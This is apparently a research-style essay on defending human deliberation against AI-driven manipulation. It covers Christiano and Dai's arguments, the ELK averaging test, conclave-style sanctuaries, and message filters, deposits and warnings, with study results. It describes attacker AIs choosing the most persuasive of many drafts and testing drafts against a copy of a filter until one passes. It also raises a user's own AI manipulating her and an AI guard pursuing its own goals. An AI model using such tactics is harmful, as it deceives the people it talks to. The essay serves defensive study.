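Suppose Alice is deciding what percentage of her resources to set aside for future generations, and her AI estimates that her considered answer would be 40. Bob sends her a letter that contains no good reason to change that answer, but both sides' AI systems predict that it will raise her stated answer by 15 points. If she then says 55, her AI subtracts the 15 and keeps its estimate at 40. If she says 60, the AI may raise its estimate a little, because the letter's predicted effect doesn't explain the extra five points. Bob could not have planned on that increase,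 since she was just as likely to say 50.

The general argument rests on a basic rule of probability, which is that nobody can expect their own best estimate to move in a particular direction. If they did expect it, they would have moved it already. Let I stand for everything Alice's AI knows before she answers, including the fact that Bob sent the letter. Its estimate at that point is E[X | I], the expected value of X given I. After hearing her answer, its estimate is E[X | I, X']. Averaged over all the answers she might give, the new estimate equals the old one:

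E[ E[X | I, X'] | I ] = E[X | I]

If Bob knows nothing that her AI doesn't, this average is his best prediction of where the estimate will end up. The letter can't change X, which is by definition free of interference. Bob's choice to send it also gives the AI no new information about X, since the AI already knows everything that led to that choice.

Bob can still deprive the AI of useful information about what Alice wants. If his letter would bring her to 90 whatever she thought before, the AI learns nothing from her answer of 90. The argument also protects only the AI's estimate. Alice may still believe what the letter led her to believe, and an AI that acts on 40 while she insists on 55 is overruling her. Christiano acknowledged that a real assistant's deference to its user would be quite different from treating her opinions as evidence. He also acknowledged that nobody has defined the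 idealized process, and that attackers may know things about other people that the defender doesn't.

The argument fails if Alice's AI knows less than Bob about how the letter will affect her. If the letter moves her by 15 points but her AI believes it will move her by only 5, the AI will hear 55, subtract 5 and get 50 instead of 40. Bob, who knew the true figure, could have predicted that error. Dai's earlier point that an attacker can learn by trial and error more easily than a defender gives some reason to expect such gaps in knowledge.

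### Looking for a pattern in the messages

Dai worried most about attacks that look like normal conversation. Christiano considered a simple version, in which the attacker's AI picks from natural-sounding drafts, as Bob's AI did with its letters. He expected the defender to notice this after a few messages.

For example, suppose that natural messages push the reader in either direction, with an average push of zero and a standard deviation of one. The attacker drafts ten messages and sends the one that pushes hardest toward his view. The largest of ten random draws from a normal distribution averages 1.54 standard deviations. One such message wouldn't stand out, because about one natural message in sixteen pushes at least that hard toward his view. But four of them produce a total push of about 6.2, while the total for four natural messages averages zero with a standard deviation of 2. The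 attacker's total is therefore about 3.1 standard deviations above average, and four natural messages would push that far toward his view only about once in a thousand times.

An attacker who pushes more gently can exert more total influence before the test catches him. If Bob's AI picks the better of only two drafts, the average push falls to 0.56 standard deviations, and it takes about thirty messages for Bob to look equally suspicious. If the pushes simply add up, he has by then moved Alice by about 17 standard deviations instead of 6. The test also produces false alarms. Someone with a thousand honest correspondents should expect about one to look this suspicious by chance.

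A more serious problem is the assumption that honest messages push equally in both directions. If Bob has good evidence for his view, his honest letters will all push the same way and might well average 1.54, so four of them would look just like four that an attacker had selected. The pattern would rule out coincidence, but if Alice's AI had thought manipulation and good evidence equally likely beforehand, it would still have no reason to favor one over the other.

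Christiano thought manipulation is hard to tell from honest influence because the attacker can see the natural messages it decided not to send and the defender can't. The defender can tell which of two messages is more persuasive and still not know whether good reasoning would lead to the same conclusion. He thought the defender would be in this position only when the right conclusion depends on something that other people know and the reader and her AI don't, or when the AI has been designed to defer to a discussion that includes those people. These cases cover much of deliberation, since people talk to others largely because others know things they don't.

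### Errors that nobody knows how to check

A defender could avoid relying on patterns if it could identify what was wrong with a particular message. Christiano had simple remedies in mind for some attacks. If a message contains a false claim, the AI can explain the error. If it contains a threat, the AI can help the reader follow whatever policy on threats she prefers.

Dai replied that an attacker could use philosophical errors that neither the reader nor her AI would recognize. Suppose a couple deciding whether to have a child receive a letter arguing that having one would be wrong because nobody can consent to being born. Their AI can check any statistics in the letter, but it has no similar way to check whether the lack of consent is a reason against having children. Mathematicians can have a computer verify each step of a proof, but philosophers have no agreed procedure like that. To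 find any error in the argument, the AI would need to know which kinds of philosophical reasoning reliably lead to true conclusions. Dai calls this the problem of metaphilosophy and regards it as unsolved.

The objection also affects the parity argument. Alice's AI could subtract the full 15 points because the example stipulated that Bob's letter gave her no good reason to change her answer, but a real letter might. Under parity, the AI already knows Bob's argument and should have allowed for it in its first estimate of X. That requires judging whether Alice would accept the argument after idealized deliberation, which is the philosophical question she was trying to answer. Parity ensures that her AI is as good as Bob's at predicting X. If both are very bad at it, Bob still can't steer the estimate, but the estimate is of little use to Alice.

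Christiano mostly proposed postponing the problem. Alice could tell her AI not to treat messages from untrusted people as evidence about what is good, and could leave the hard moral questions until the dangerous period was over. He worried that people would not wait, and might keep arguing on the internet and tell their AI systems not to protect them from the results. He compared manipulation to computer security, and thought it might be too hard for civilization to handle, though he saw no great difficulty in principle.

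Dai was less willing to assume that people could recover later. They might come to rely on AI advisers that are extremely convincing but bad at philosophy. Or they might be frightened by constant change and ask their AI systems to protect their present values, even though the systems could not tell philosophical progress from drift. The comparison with computer security supports Dai's view, because a hacked bank can eventually find out that its money is gone and learn from the attack, while someone convinced by a bad argument may never find out that it was bad.

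### Comparing possible selves

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) proposes a test that does not require the AI to find the error. The test relies on manipulation being rare unless somebody is selecting for it. The paper's goal is to train AI systems to answer plain questions honestly, such as whether a diamond is still in its vault or someone has tampered with the camera, but honest answers to such questions would not reveal subtle manipulation. A person looking at her predicted future can learn that she is alive and well fed, but she can't distinguish a clever plan that works for reasons she doesn't understand from chance.

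Their example is a ten-second advertisement, carefully chosen by a brilliant marketer who wants as many paperclips as possible to exist. A woman watches it, and five years later she decides that paperclips are wonderful and devotes herself to making them. Nothing in those five years looks wrong. If her AI relies only on predicting what she will conclude after long thought, it will predict that she wants paperclips and help her make them.

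But she could have watched many other advertisements instead. Before watching, she had no strong preference among them, so the versions of her who watched different ones all look equally good to her. Her AI can predict what each version would conclude. Suppose ninety-nine out of a hundred possible selves think a world devoted to paperclips would be terrible, and the one who saw the marketer's advertisement disagrees. The AI follows the ninety-nine. It doesn't need to understand how the advertisement worked, or even to know that it was manipulative.

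This averaging test is meant to approximate the comparison that the attacker's discarded drafts would have provided. If Bob's view is well supported, Alice should also tend to reach it after reading other letters she would have been equally happy to receive. If she reaches it only after reading the letters Bob's AI picked, her conclusion is probably due more to the selection than to the evidence. The same report describes a delegation chain, in which each person, real or predicted, chooses whom to trust with the next judgment. The averaging test is meant to keep manipulated people from taking over the chain.

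Christiano and colleagues also considered the danger of the person's own AI manipulating her, since making people pleased with the results may be easier than producing good ones. They propose having someone outside a predicted future judge that future, so that the AI gains nothing by making the people inside it easy to please.

The test requires the AI to predict what would have happened if an adversary had acted differently. Christiano and colleagues were unsure whether anyone could get reliable answers to such questions, even from an honest AI. An AI that did not know an adversary existed would be no help. More probably, the AI would know in general terms that someone was trying to promote paperclips but be unable to list the messages that person had considered. Christiano and colleagues hoped that general reasoning would be enough in that case, which they thought plausible but far from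 certain.

Averaging can also discard rare good ideas. Across all the conversations Aristotle might have had in Athens, most versions of him would presumably have kept defending slavery. If one version had met someone with a decisive argument against it, the test would have treated that version much like the woman who wanted paperclips. The requirement that the selves look equally good in advance gives some protection, but only if Aristotle could see the value of such conversations before having them. If he had thought it better to hear from slaves and from critics of slavery, the AI would have given more weight to the versions of him who did.

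### When normal conditions are the exception

Christiano and colleagues described a case in which their own test fails even though nobody is manipulating anyone. Suppose people can think properly only in air of a certain composition and pressure. In slightly different air they feel fine, but their reasoning goes wrong too slowly for an outside observer to notice. An AI applying the averaging test imagines people living in many kinds of air. Only the minority breathing normal air stay sane, so the test treats the conclusions of the mad majority as correct.

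Counting possible selves fails because it can't distinguish between two reasons a conclusion might be unusual. An adversary may have selected the conditions that produced it, as with the advertisement, or the conclusion may depend on conditions that human reasoning needs, as with the air.

In reply, Christiano and colleagues treat the average as a presumption that other arguments can override. One such argument is that a particular situation closely resembles the conditions in which humans evolved and have lived. Without knowing why air matters, the AI could notice that people have always breathed a certain mixture and prefer the conclusions they reach while breathing it. It should not simply favour whatever would happen by default, because a manipulator may already have influenced the default. Where the AI is unsure, it could shield people from some changes, or agree with other AI systems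 to make changes slowly.

They considered this problem easier than manipulation because no intelligent opponent is looking for the conditions that would do the most harm. They saw it as a general difficulty of rapid technological change, and thought cautious people could handle it at first with fairly simple reasoning.

That is convincing for air, where one can measure how far a new mixture departs from the old. It is harder to say which social conditions people need to think well. Humans have always reasoned with others, usually amid gossip, preaching and propaganda. They have no history of reasoning alongside machines that can predict their responses, which is an argument for removing the machines. But they also have little history of deliberating for years while cut off from nearly everyone else, so an AI that followed the rule would have to decide which departure from the past is worse.

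## Physical sanctuaries

Members of a physical sanctuary accept isolation to escape machines that can predict their responses. The sanctuary shuts out all outside influence, so nobody has to distinguish manipulation from honest persuasion. But the members also lose every good argument from outside, and their conclusions depend heavily on what they already believed when they arrived.

Nobody seems to have published a detailed plan for a physical sanctuary. The closest is a forum note, *When fooming, uphold the option to live in an AGI-free world* ("fooming" means an AI rapidly improving itself). It proposes that anyone who starts such a process set aside a galaxy without AGI (artificial general intelligence, or AI with abilities as broad as a person's), except for any AI needed to enforce the ban. Anyone alive today could choose to move there and would wake on a planet as much like Earth before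 AGI as possible. Nothing outside the galaxy could affect them. It might be so remote that the expansion of the universe would prevent them from seeing any other civilization.

The ban could last 100 years, 1,000 years or forever. The author is pessimistic about AI and thinks an outcome this good has less than a 1% chance. The proposal is mainly meant to make people think about how much a self-improving AI would have to get right. It also describes a place to live, whereas a sanctuary for deliberation has to produce conclusions that people outside can use. Anyone designing such a sanctuary would have to borrow from institutions that already isolate people.

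### Setting one up

Suppose twelve people are to spend ten years in a sanctuary working out whether humanity should settle other stars, and on what terms. Choosing them at random would make it harder to manipulate them beforehand. An attacker who can work on a thousand people for years, and who knows which twelve will enter, can target all of them. If the organizers draw the twelve from 50 million adults just before the sanctuary closes, the chance that any of them was a target is about 1 in 4,000. The draw doesn't help if the attacker has influenced everybody at once, for example through a popular chatbot.

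The people drawn would then be screened. *Anti-Superpersuasion Interventions*, a forum essay about protecting the employees who first talk to a new AI model, suggests choosing people who have a history of good psychological health and stay calm under stress. Ideally they would have little or no online presence, so that the model could not profile them. The essay also recommends repeating the screening every few months. These criteria would suit a sanctuary, but they undo some of the benefit of a random draw. They shrink the pool, give power to whoever sets the tests, and favour calm people with little online presence, who may not be typical of humanity.

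The best-documented model for the perimeter is the papal conclave, where the cardinals of the Catholic Church elect a pope. Under the Vatican's *Universi Dominici Gregis* (1996), since partly amended, they may not write to or telephone anyone outside, read newspapers, listen to the radio or watch television until the election is over. Anyone who happens to meet a cardinal in Vatican City may not talk to him. Technicians search the Sistine Chapel for hidden recorders and transmitters. A cardinal who urgently needs to contact someone must convince a committee of other cardinals, and all cardinals are instructed to deal with pending business before they go in.

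Members would need few books for an election but thousands for ten years of deliberation. Books printed before persuasive AI existed are the safest, since no AI can have written them to influence the members. An attacker might still influence which old books are included, and even a selection of honestly written books can mislead people. Bringing in a whole existing library would give an attacker less influence over the selection than drawing up a reading list would.

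Members would also need a rule about which tools to allow. Amish communities consider how a technology would affect community life before accepting it, and many have kept telephones out of their homes but shared one in a nearby shed. A sanctuary could similarly accept calculators and word processors but refuse any machine that can hold a conversation.

A sanctuary also needs people to cook, clean and look after the sick. The conclave has cooks, housekeepers, two doctors, and priests who hear confessions in several languages. Senior cardinals approve all these helpers, who swear perpetual secrecy about the voting. *Normas nonnullas* (Benedict XVI, 2013) made excommunication the automatic penalty for breaking that oath. According to the Irish news site The Journal, the 2025 conclave needed 70 to 80 helpers for its 133 cardinals. Over ten years, staff who went home at night could carry messages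 in, so a sanctuary would have to keep its staff inside too or leave the chores to its members. Either way, it would need a plan for anyone who needed surgery.

A cardinal who leaves a conclave because of illness, or for another reason the majority accept as grave, may return. One who leaves without such a reason may not, and the others go on voting without him. A sanctuary would have to be stricter about returns, because someone who has spent a month in hospital, reading the news and talking to visitors, could unknowingly bring back a manipulator's argument.

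The organizers should fix the length of the stay before anyone enters. Otherwise, whoever controls the gate could keep the members inside until they reached a convenient answer, or the members might agree on something just to go home. The members would send out a single statement at the end and no progress reports, because an attacker who had found a hidden way in could use such reports to see how well it was working. After a conclave, the cardinals' notes on the voting are burned with the ballots, and the new pope receives a sealed record of the results. A sanctuary would presumably have to publish its reasoning as well as its decision, although how much could stay secret is a separate question.

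### The conclave of 2025

The most recent conclave tested such a perimeter against ordinary modern electronics. The Vatican announced that it would cut the mobile phone signal throughout the city state, except in St Peter's Square, from 3 p.m. on 7 May until the cardinals had elected a pope (NDTV, *Vatican To Cut Phone Signal During Conclave To Elect New Pope*, 2025). The Catalan newspaper Ara described jammers in both the Sistine Chapel and the residence where the cardinals slept.

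Accounts differ on what happened to the cardinals' own phones. Ara reported that a Vatican spokesman said the cardinals would leave them in their rooms and that nobody would search them. The Italian Catholic news agency SIR wrote that cardinals had to hand over their devices before entering the chapel. It also noted that nobody had officially confirmed a popular story about a Faraday cage, a metal enclosure that blocks radio signals.

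Just before the first vote in the conclave that elected Pope Leo, security officials detected an active mobile connection inside the chapel. One of the older cardinals then found a phone in his pocket and handed it over. The story comes from a book by two Vatican correspondents, which Reuters summarized in a report carried by Interaksyon as *Cardinal found with phone during secret conclave to elect Pope Leo* (2026). The book gives no sign that he meant to use the phone. Officials detected it only because it was transmitting, and a device that silently received messages would have been much harder to find.

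The same book used interviews with cardinals to reveal how the voting went, which they had sworn never to disclose without the pope's permission. Robert Prevost, now Pope Leo XIV, had between 20 and 30 votes on the first ballot and 108 on the fourth. The book came out less than ten months after the election. Messages getting into a sanctuary are a greater danger than information getting out, but the leak is a reason not to rely on oaths alone, even when the people swearing them are devout and the secret is only a vote count.

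The cardinals' isolation also began late. Under the 1996 rules, they wait at least fifteen days after a pope's death before starting the conclave, and during that time they may discuss the election and read whatever they like. They are urged not to let the media or pressure groups sway them, but this is hard to enforce. Anyone who wanted to influence the result would concentrate their efforts in those two weeks.

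### Longer confinement

*Inside the Sistine Chapel during the conclave* (O'Reilly, 2026) reports that the 2025 conclave lasted 24 hours and 23 minutes. A ten-year stay in a sanctuary would be about 3,600 times as long, so the conclave doesn't show how people would bear one.

Sequestered juries come a little closer to a physical sanctuary. In a few criminal trials, the judge houses the jurors in a hotel, where court officers control their news and telephone calls. The jury in O. J. Simpson's murder trial in Los Angeles lived like this for about nine months in 1995. The judge dismissed ten jurors during the trial, and in April many of the jurors wore dark clothes to court to protest the removal of three of their guards. The jury reached a verdict after less than four hours of deliberation. They may have found the case easy, but people who badly want to go home are not in the best state to deliberate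 slowly.

The longest well-known experiment is Mars-500, in which six men spent 520 days in a mock spacecraft in Moscow in 2010 and 2011. All six stayed to the end. The sleep researcher Mathias Basner and colleagues tracked the crew and found that two of the men showed no sign of distress or disturbed behaviour. Two others accounted for 85% of the conflicts the crew reported, and one man reported symptoms of depression almost every week. The crew reported five times as many conflicts with mission control as with each other.

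Like the Simpson jurors, who quarrelled over their guards, the Mars-500 crew came into conflict with the people who ran their confinement, in their case mission control. Members of a sanctuary might do the same. Their stay would be seven times as long as Mars-500, and they couldn't exchange messages with the outside as that crew did, but they would have more space and could go outdoors. Basner's team measured sleep, mood and alertness, so their data don't show whether confinement makes people better or worse at moral reasoning.

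### Members who were manipulated before entry

A wall gives no protection against what the members already believe. Suppose each of the twelve has a 5% chance of having been manipulated before entering, independently of the others. The chance that all twelve have escaped it is 0.95 multiplied by itself twelve times, or 54%. So the chance that the sanctuary contains at least one manipulated member is

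1 − 0.95¹² ≈ 46%

To get that figure down to 5%, the organizers would need to screen well enough that each member had less than a 1 in 200 chance of having been manipulated. The forum note about an AGI-free galaxy suggests reversing any earlier manipulation before people decide whether to go, or consulting them as they were before AGI existed. But reversing manipulation requires recognizing it, which is the difficulty the sanctuary was meant to avoid.

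Making the group smaller reduces the chance of admitting someone who has been manipulated, but it also makes it easier for manipulated members to outvote the others.

| Members | Chance that at least one has been manipulated | Chance that a majority have |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 14% | 1 in 140 |
| 5 | 23% | 1 in 860 |
| 12 | 46% | 1 in 2 million |

If the members decide by majority vote and manipulation doesn't spread between them, a group of twelve is far safer than a group of three. *Anti-Superpersuasion Interventions* explicitly assumes that manipulation doesn't spread. An AI might manipulate Alice, but she could not then manipulate Bob in the same way unless she had picked up something she felt compelled to tell everyone. This assumption may be reasonable for a technique that depends on an AI's speed or its knowledge of one person's weaknesses. It is much less reasonable for a bad philosophical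 argument, which Alice can repeat as well as an AI can. In a sanctuary, she would have ten years to repeat it to people who came there to listen to arguments. The 46% chance that at least one member is manipulated then matters more than the 1 in 2 million chance that a majority are.

The assumption that the members' risks are independent may be even less realistic. Suppose all twelve have relied on the same AI adviser, and there is a 5% chance it has been steering its users towards one view. The chance that at least one member is affected falls from 46% to 5%, but the chance of a manipulated majority rises to 5%, about a hundred thousand times higher than before. Organizers should therefore worry more about what the members have in common than about whether any one of them has been manipulated. They could look for people who used different AI systems, or none, and who get their news in different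 languages.

They could also set up several sanctuaries. If they divide the twelve into four groups of three that never meet, there is a 90% chance that at least three of the groups contain nobody who has been manipulated. A view that one person brought in can then spread to only two others, and outsiders can compare four conclusions instead of accepting one. If three groups agree and the fourth doesn't, outsiders have a reason to look more closely at the fourth, though its members may just have had a better idea. However, each person has only two others to think with.

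### New knowledge and moral growth

Wei Dai warns that avoiding everyone else would damage a person's moral development. People find out what is wrong with their values largely by meeting others who don't share them.

People who isolate themselves as a group lose less than someone who does so alone. Dai thought it plausible that explicit reasoning would eventually reach correct judgments if people had enough time and could discuss things with others who meant them well, although this might be true only of the few who are especially good at such reasoning. A sanctuary could provide the time and the company, but not the experience of people who aren't there. Twelve free men of Aristotle's Athens could have debated slavery honestly and without interference for ten years and still have approved of it, because none of them had been a slave. Choosing participants carefully would help with disagreements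 the organizers know about, but not with perspectives nobody has yet thought to include.

A related problem is that people inside a sanctuary could miss new discoveries. Twelve people who went in before anyone knew whether the nearest stars had habitable planets might spend years on a question that a telescope had already settled. The note about the AGI-free galaxy suggests a partial solution: giving people textbooks of better science and mathematics than humanity has now. But AI systems would have written those textbooks. The note's author finds even this help frightening, because each addition would change human life considerably, and wants people to stop and think before accepting any.

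Sending in new information during the stay would keep the members better informed, but someone would have to choose what to send, which would introduce a filter with all the usual weaknesses. A more modest remedy is for the members to write down which facts their conclusions depend on. If they decide that settling a planet is acceptable only if it has no native life, people outside can apply that rule to planets the members never heard of. This works when new knowledge answers a question the members thought to ask, but it doesn't help when a discovery would have changed the question.

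### Guards

A sanctuary's guards control what enters and leaves and, ultimately, whether it continues to exist. They live outside, where AI systems can reach them. Suppose there are 20 guards, and any one of them could slip a message in. If each independently has a 5% chance of having been manipulated, the chance that at least one has been is 64%. Organizers could reduce this risk by having guards work in fixed pairs drawn from rival organizations, so that neither can open the gate alone. The chance that both members of at least one pair have been manipulated is then about 2.5%, if the risks are still independent.

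The Vatican tightened its own arrangements in 2013, when Benedict XVI extended the staff's oath to the technicians who search for hidden recorders, according to the Catholic Bishops' Conference of England and Wales' *Pope Benedict XVI issues Motu Proprio 'Normas nonnullas'*. The cardinals also draw lots to decide who will count the votes and who will check the count, so nobody can know in advance whom to corrupt. They can't change any substantial part of the election procedure, even unanimously. A similar rule in a sanctuary would prevent a persuasive guard or member from talking the others into opening the gate early.

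Rules are harder to enforce against powerful people. Governments discuss secrets in rooms built to block eavesdropping, where phones are banned. In October 2019, about two dozen Republican members of the US Congress walked into one of these rooms in the Capitol to protest an impeachment inquiry, and some brought their phones. A sanctuary whose conclusions mattered to the whole world would face the same problem, because it would attract people at least as powerful.

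AI guards would not be intimidated, but a place meant to be free of AI would then depend on it. The AGI-free proposal accepts this. The AI that enforces the ban would probably have to stay more capable than the people it guards for as long as the ban lasts, and it would have to interpret the ban in cases nobody had foreseen, such as people who gradually add computing to their own brains. If it began to pursue its own goals, nobody inside could stop it. Such a sanctuary can protect people from other people's AI systems only after someone has built at least one reliably aligned AI.

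Letting members leave provides some check on any guard, human or artificial. Those who leave can report mistreatment or tampering with the group's books, and outsiders have less reason to suspect that the group's conclusions were forced on it. But those who leave are unlikely to be a random sample. If most of them disagree with the rest, the remaining members will find it easier to agree, and their statement will look more unanimous than the original twelve would have been. The organizers could reduce that distortion by asking each departing member to write a dissent and publishing it with the final result.

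## Controlled information environments

People can also remain in society and filter the messages that reach them. They keep their jobs, their friends and their access to new discoveries, but they depend on the filter, and every filter lets some manipulation through and blocks some honest messages.

In an exchange with Wei Dai, Paul Christiano imagined a future with far more messages than today, in which he would ignore most strangers. Automated systems would analyze a message before he saw it and report what effect its sender intended, so that he could decide whether to read it. An attacker usually could not force him to see a message, just as attackers today usually cannot shoot at him.

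Christiano expected some people to be more careful than others. Those who were easiest to manipulate would in effect lose their say over the future while the danger lasted. He expected many of them to regain it later through states that still cared about their welfare. Excluding them is a serious problem if the purpose is to find out what humanity as a whole wants.

### Explaining a message before it is read

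Suppose Alice receives a letter from Bob, and her AI tells her that reading it will probably make her more willing to give up land, mostly by making her feel guilty. She can then skip the letter, or read it and take the guilt's influence into account.

In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026) had 488 Americans ask a chatbot for advice. They did not reveal that the chatbot had instructions to steer participants towards something harmful, such as risky investments. About half of the participants saw a notice after the third reply warning that the chatbot could be manipulative. They also saw a tag on each reply that used a manipulative tactic, and could click on the reply to see the manipulative phrase, the name of the tactic and the hidden aim it might serve. Their beliefs moved 78% less towards the chatbot's aim than those of participants who saw no explanations.

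But the defence had an advantage that it would not have in real life, because the chatbot planned its tactics before writing and the interface took its explanations from that plan. Another AI tried to identify the tactics from the text of 100 replies. On a scale where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement, it scored only 0.01 to 0.11 against two human readers, who scored only 0.35 to 0.49 with each other. The trial therefore shows how well explanations work when the defender knows what the manipulator is doing, which is roughly what Christiano assumes in his parity argument.

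Cruder manipulation is easier to spot. In *AI Watchdog*, Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues (2026) had a chatbot flatter its users, praise one hotel over a better one, and claim to remember the smell of bread. Two people who independently looked for such tactics scored 0.78 on the same scale. Someone trying to change Alice's idea of a good life would presumably be more careful.

Explanations also take time to read. In interviews before their main trial, Smith and colleagues found that people rarely used a panel listing every tactic so far, because it overwhelmed them. They preferred a small tag under the message, with details on request. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* draws a similar lesson from the "community notes" on X, which seem to work better than earlier fact-checking partly because they quickly put written context next to a claim. An AI that checked arguments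 in the same way could earn trust by building a good record. People can compare that record with what later turns out to be true when the arguments are about facts, but not when they are about morality.

### How many honest messages a filter stops

Suppose 1 message in 1,000 is manipulative. A filter catches 99% of the manipulative messages and wrongly stops 2% of the honest ones. Out of 100,000 messages, 100 are manipulative and 99,900 are honest. The filter stops 99 of the manipulative messages and lets one through, but it also stops 1,998 honest ones. The honest share of everything it blocks is

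1,998 / (1,998 + 99) ≈ 95%

Someone who gets 100 messages a day would receive 100,000 in less than three years. Over that time, the filter would block about two of her honest messages a day and let one manipulative message through in total. These results depend heavily on how common manipulation is, as the table shows for the same filter and number of messages.

| Manipulative messages | Manipulative messages that get through | Honest messages stopped | Honest share of what the filter stops |
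|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 | 1,998 | 95% |
| 1 in 100 | 10 | 1,980 | 67% |
| 1 in 10 | 100 | 1,800 | 15% |

As long as manipulation is rare, people will find that nearly everything in the blocked folder is harmless, and many will turn the filter off. If manipulation becomes common, blocking will look much more sensible, but a hundred manipulative messages will get through.

A false alarm does less damage when a filter attaches a warning to a message than when it blocks the message, since the reader can still look at it. But false warnings still do harm. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite an experiment in which a monitor's mistakes turned people away from accurate content.

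The 99% figure also holds only if senders don't adapt. If Bob has a copy of the filter, he can test drafts at home until one passes. If each draft independently has a 1% chance of passing, he has an even chance of success within 69 drafts. He would then send only that draft, so Alice's AI would never see the ones that failed.

### Deposits and legal liability

Christiano wanted anyone seeking his attention to normally put down a deposit or accept legal liability, and to pay if their message did something he would judge harmful on reflection. This could help even if the defence discovered the harm too late or caught only a few attempts, because attackers would still risk having to pay for each attempt.

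Suppose the deposit is £10, and a sender forfeits it whenever the filter described above stops a message. An honest sender will lose 2% of deposits, an average of 20 pence per message. An attacker who can't test drafts privately will lose 99 deposits on average, or £990, before one manipulative message gets through, and losses of that size might well end mass fraud.

A £10,000 deposit would not stop someone with a great deal to gain. A successful manipulation would cost them about £990,000, which is trivial if the prize is a share of the world's resources. Honest senders would lose an average of £200 per message, and most people could not afford to write to Alice at all, so she would hear mainly from the rich.

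Another weakness of liability after the fact is that somebody must notice the harm. A person who was talked into a bad moral theory may instead be grateful to whoever persuaded her.

### Proof of origin

A digital signature can prove that a message came from a particular sender and that nobody altered it on the way. Forethought's *AI tools for collective epistemics* proposes a broader tool, provenance tracing, which would let anyone instantly see where a claim came from and how well supported it is. The proposal also includes tracking how reliable each speaker has been on each topic.

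Tracing would help most when many messages have one source. Suppose seven friends tell Alice that a treaty is unfair, and she thinks each independent opinion should double the odds that it is. Seven independent opinions would multiply the odds by 128, but if all seven friends are repeating an argument from the same AI-written briefing, the odds should only double. People often treat repeated opinions like these as independent, a mistake that psychologists and economists call correlation neglect.

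But a signature doesn't show why the sender chose those words. Bob can sign a letter that his AI picked from a thousand drafts. A friend can honestly sign an argument she believes is her own, although she absorbed it from a chatbot months ago. To trace the argument back to the chatbot, the system would need a record of nearly everything she had read and heard, and many people would rather risk the manipulation than allow such a record.

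### An approved list of influences

People could list in advance the influences they want, instead of looking for bad ones. Christiano suggested such a list in a discussion of how to keep AI systems from subtly manipulating their users. It would include things such as living a normal life, eating normal food and breathing normal air. Alice might add talks with her sister, a university library and a monthly meeting with people who disagree with her. She would take only the influences on her list as a guide to what is good.

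Christiano didn't expect anyone to write a list that would last for decades. Instead, a person in 2028 would judge whether the life planned for 2029 was a good way to become wiser. The person living that life in 2029 would then judge the plan for 2030. Christiano called this chain of delegation a bit scary, but on reflection no worse than the present arrangement, in which people use their own faculties to plan the next year. Each step requires only the kind of judgment people already make about tomorrow, and people can take the steps slowly while AI systems defend them.

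With an approved list, the defender doesn't have to recognize every new trick, but must approve each channel without knowing what will come through it. If Alice's sister is on the list, Bob's AI has a reason to befriend the sister. More generally, as Christiano acknowledged, it is hard to approve the good part of social life without also approving the rivalry that comes with it.

A list also leaves out whatever its author has never heard of. Alice can add "people who disagree with me", but she will look for them in disputes she already knows about. She could set aside some time for strangers chosen at random, which would bring in new ideas but also expose her to some risk of manipulation.

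### Limits on length and complexity

Some inputs make people reason badly, somewhat as some inputs make software fail, and an attacker may be able to find them. Christiano's idea of security amplification is to combine many people, or many AI copies of a careful reasoner, into a system for which such inputs are harder to find than for any one member. One way is to break a long message into pieces. Each member sees a small piece, answers a simple question about it and passes on a short answer, so that nobody reads the whole message. An attack then works only if it still has its effect when the message is split up this way.

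Limiting the length of messages helps because it reduces the number of possible messages. If an answer must consist of two words from a list of 1,000, there are only a million possible answers, and a defending AI could check each one in advance. With ten words there are 10³⁰, too many to check. Having fewer possible messages also limits what an attacker can gain by selecting among them. If Bob can answer only yes or no, for example, there are only two messages to choose from.

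A milder limit, such as holding the AI to human length and speed, may not be enough. When Hackenburg's team did this, the AI remained about as persuasive as the coached debaters.

The drawback is that some good arguments are long. A reader who sees one paragraph of a book on ethics can check that paragraph but not whether the book is coherent as a whole, and she can't use much of what she knows about the rest of life. If a hundred people each handle a fragment, the system may reach a sound conclusion that none of them understands. This could be acceptable for screening Alice's mail, but it would be a poor way for her to work out what she wants.

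### Labels, warnings and advance training

Simpler defences warn people and rely on them to be careful. Since August 2026, Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act has required companies to ensure that people know when they are talking to an AI. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, tested that approach on 1,500 British adults in the week before the rule took effect. Each participant talked to a chatbot that argued for one of 60 policies. Some saw no label, others saw a prominent notice that the content was AI-generated, and another group saw both the notice and the chatbot's instructions, which told it what to argue for and to hide its purpose.

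Poonsiriwong and colleagues tested warnings that appear during a conversation. In their study, 150 people in five groups planned a trip to Paris and researched a presentation with a chatbot that sometimes tried to steer them. Some participants had a cartoon dog on the screen that barked when a separate AI detected manipulation. In one version they could dismiss the warning, and in another they had to write a reply before continuing.

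| Defence | What the researchers measured | Without the defence | With the defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice that the content is AI-generated (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr) | Change in attitude, on a 100-point scale | 12.6 | 13.1 |
| The same notice plus the chatbot's aim and instructions (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr) | Change in attitude, on a 100-point scale | 12.6 | 6.3 |
| Warning that users can dismiss (Poonsiriwong and colleagues) | Share of manipulative suggestions accepted | 71.7% | 53.7% |
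| Warning that requires a written reply (Poonsiriwong and colleagues) | Share of manipulative suggestions accepted | 71.7% | 63.0% (could be chance) |

The AI label probably failed because it gave people no new information. At least 98% of participants in every group, including those who saw no label, knew that they had talked to an AI. But participants didn't know what the chatbot was trying to do.

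Even a general warning can make people less susceptible to AI persuasion. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, ran two experiments with 3,208 Americans. Before talking to a chatbot that argued against their political views, some participants read a short text explaining that people can instruct AI systems to persuade and that such systems may present information selectively. Attitudes moved by about 8 points out of 100 without a warning, and warnings cut that movement by 48%. Also telling participants which side the chatbot would take had no detectable additional effect. The warnings did not measurably reduce participants' general trust in AI.

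Inoculation, as psychologists use the term, is advance training that shows people weakened examples of manipulation. *From Diagnosis to Inoculation* (2026) describes a field experiment that showed 90-second training videos to about 5.4 million YouTube users. According to a review of 33 experiments cited by Poonsiriwong and colleagues, inoculation helps people tell good information from bad without making them distrust everything. Most of that evidence concerns posts and articles, though. In Poonsiriwong and colleagues' own trial, briefing people on manipulative tactics before a conversation had no significant effect, but with about 30 people in each group, they could easily have missed a modest one.

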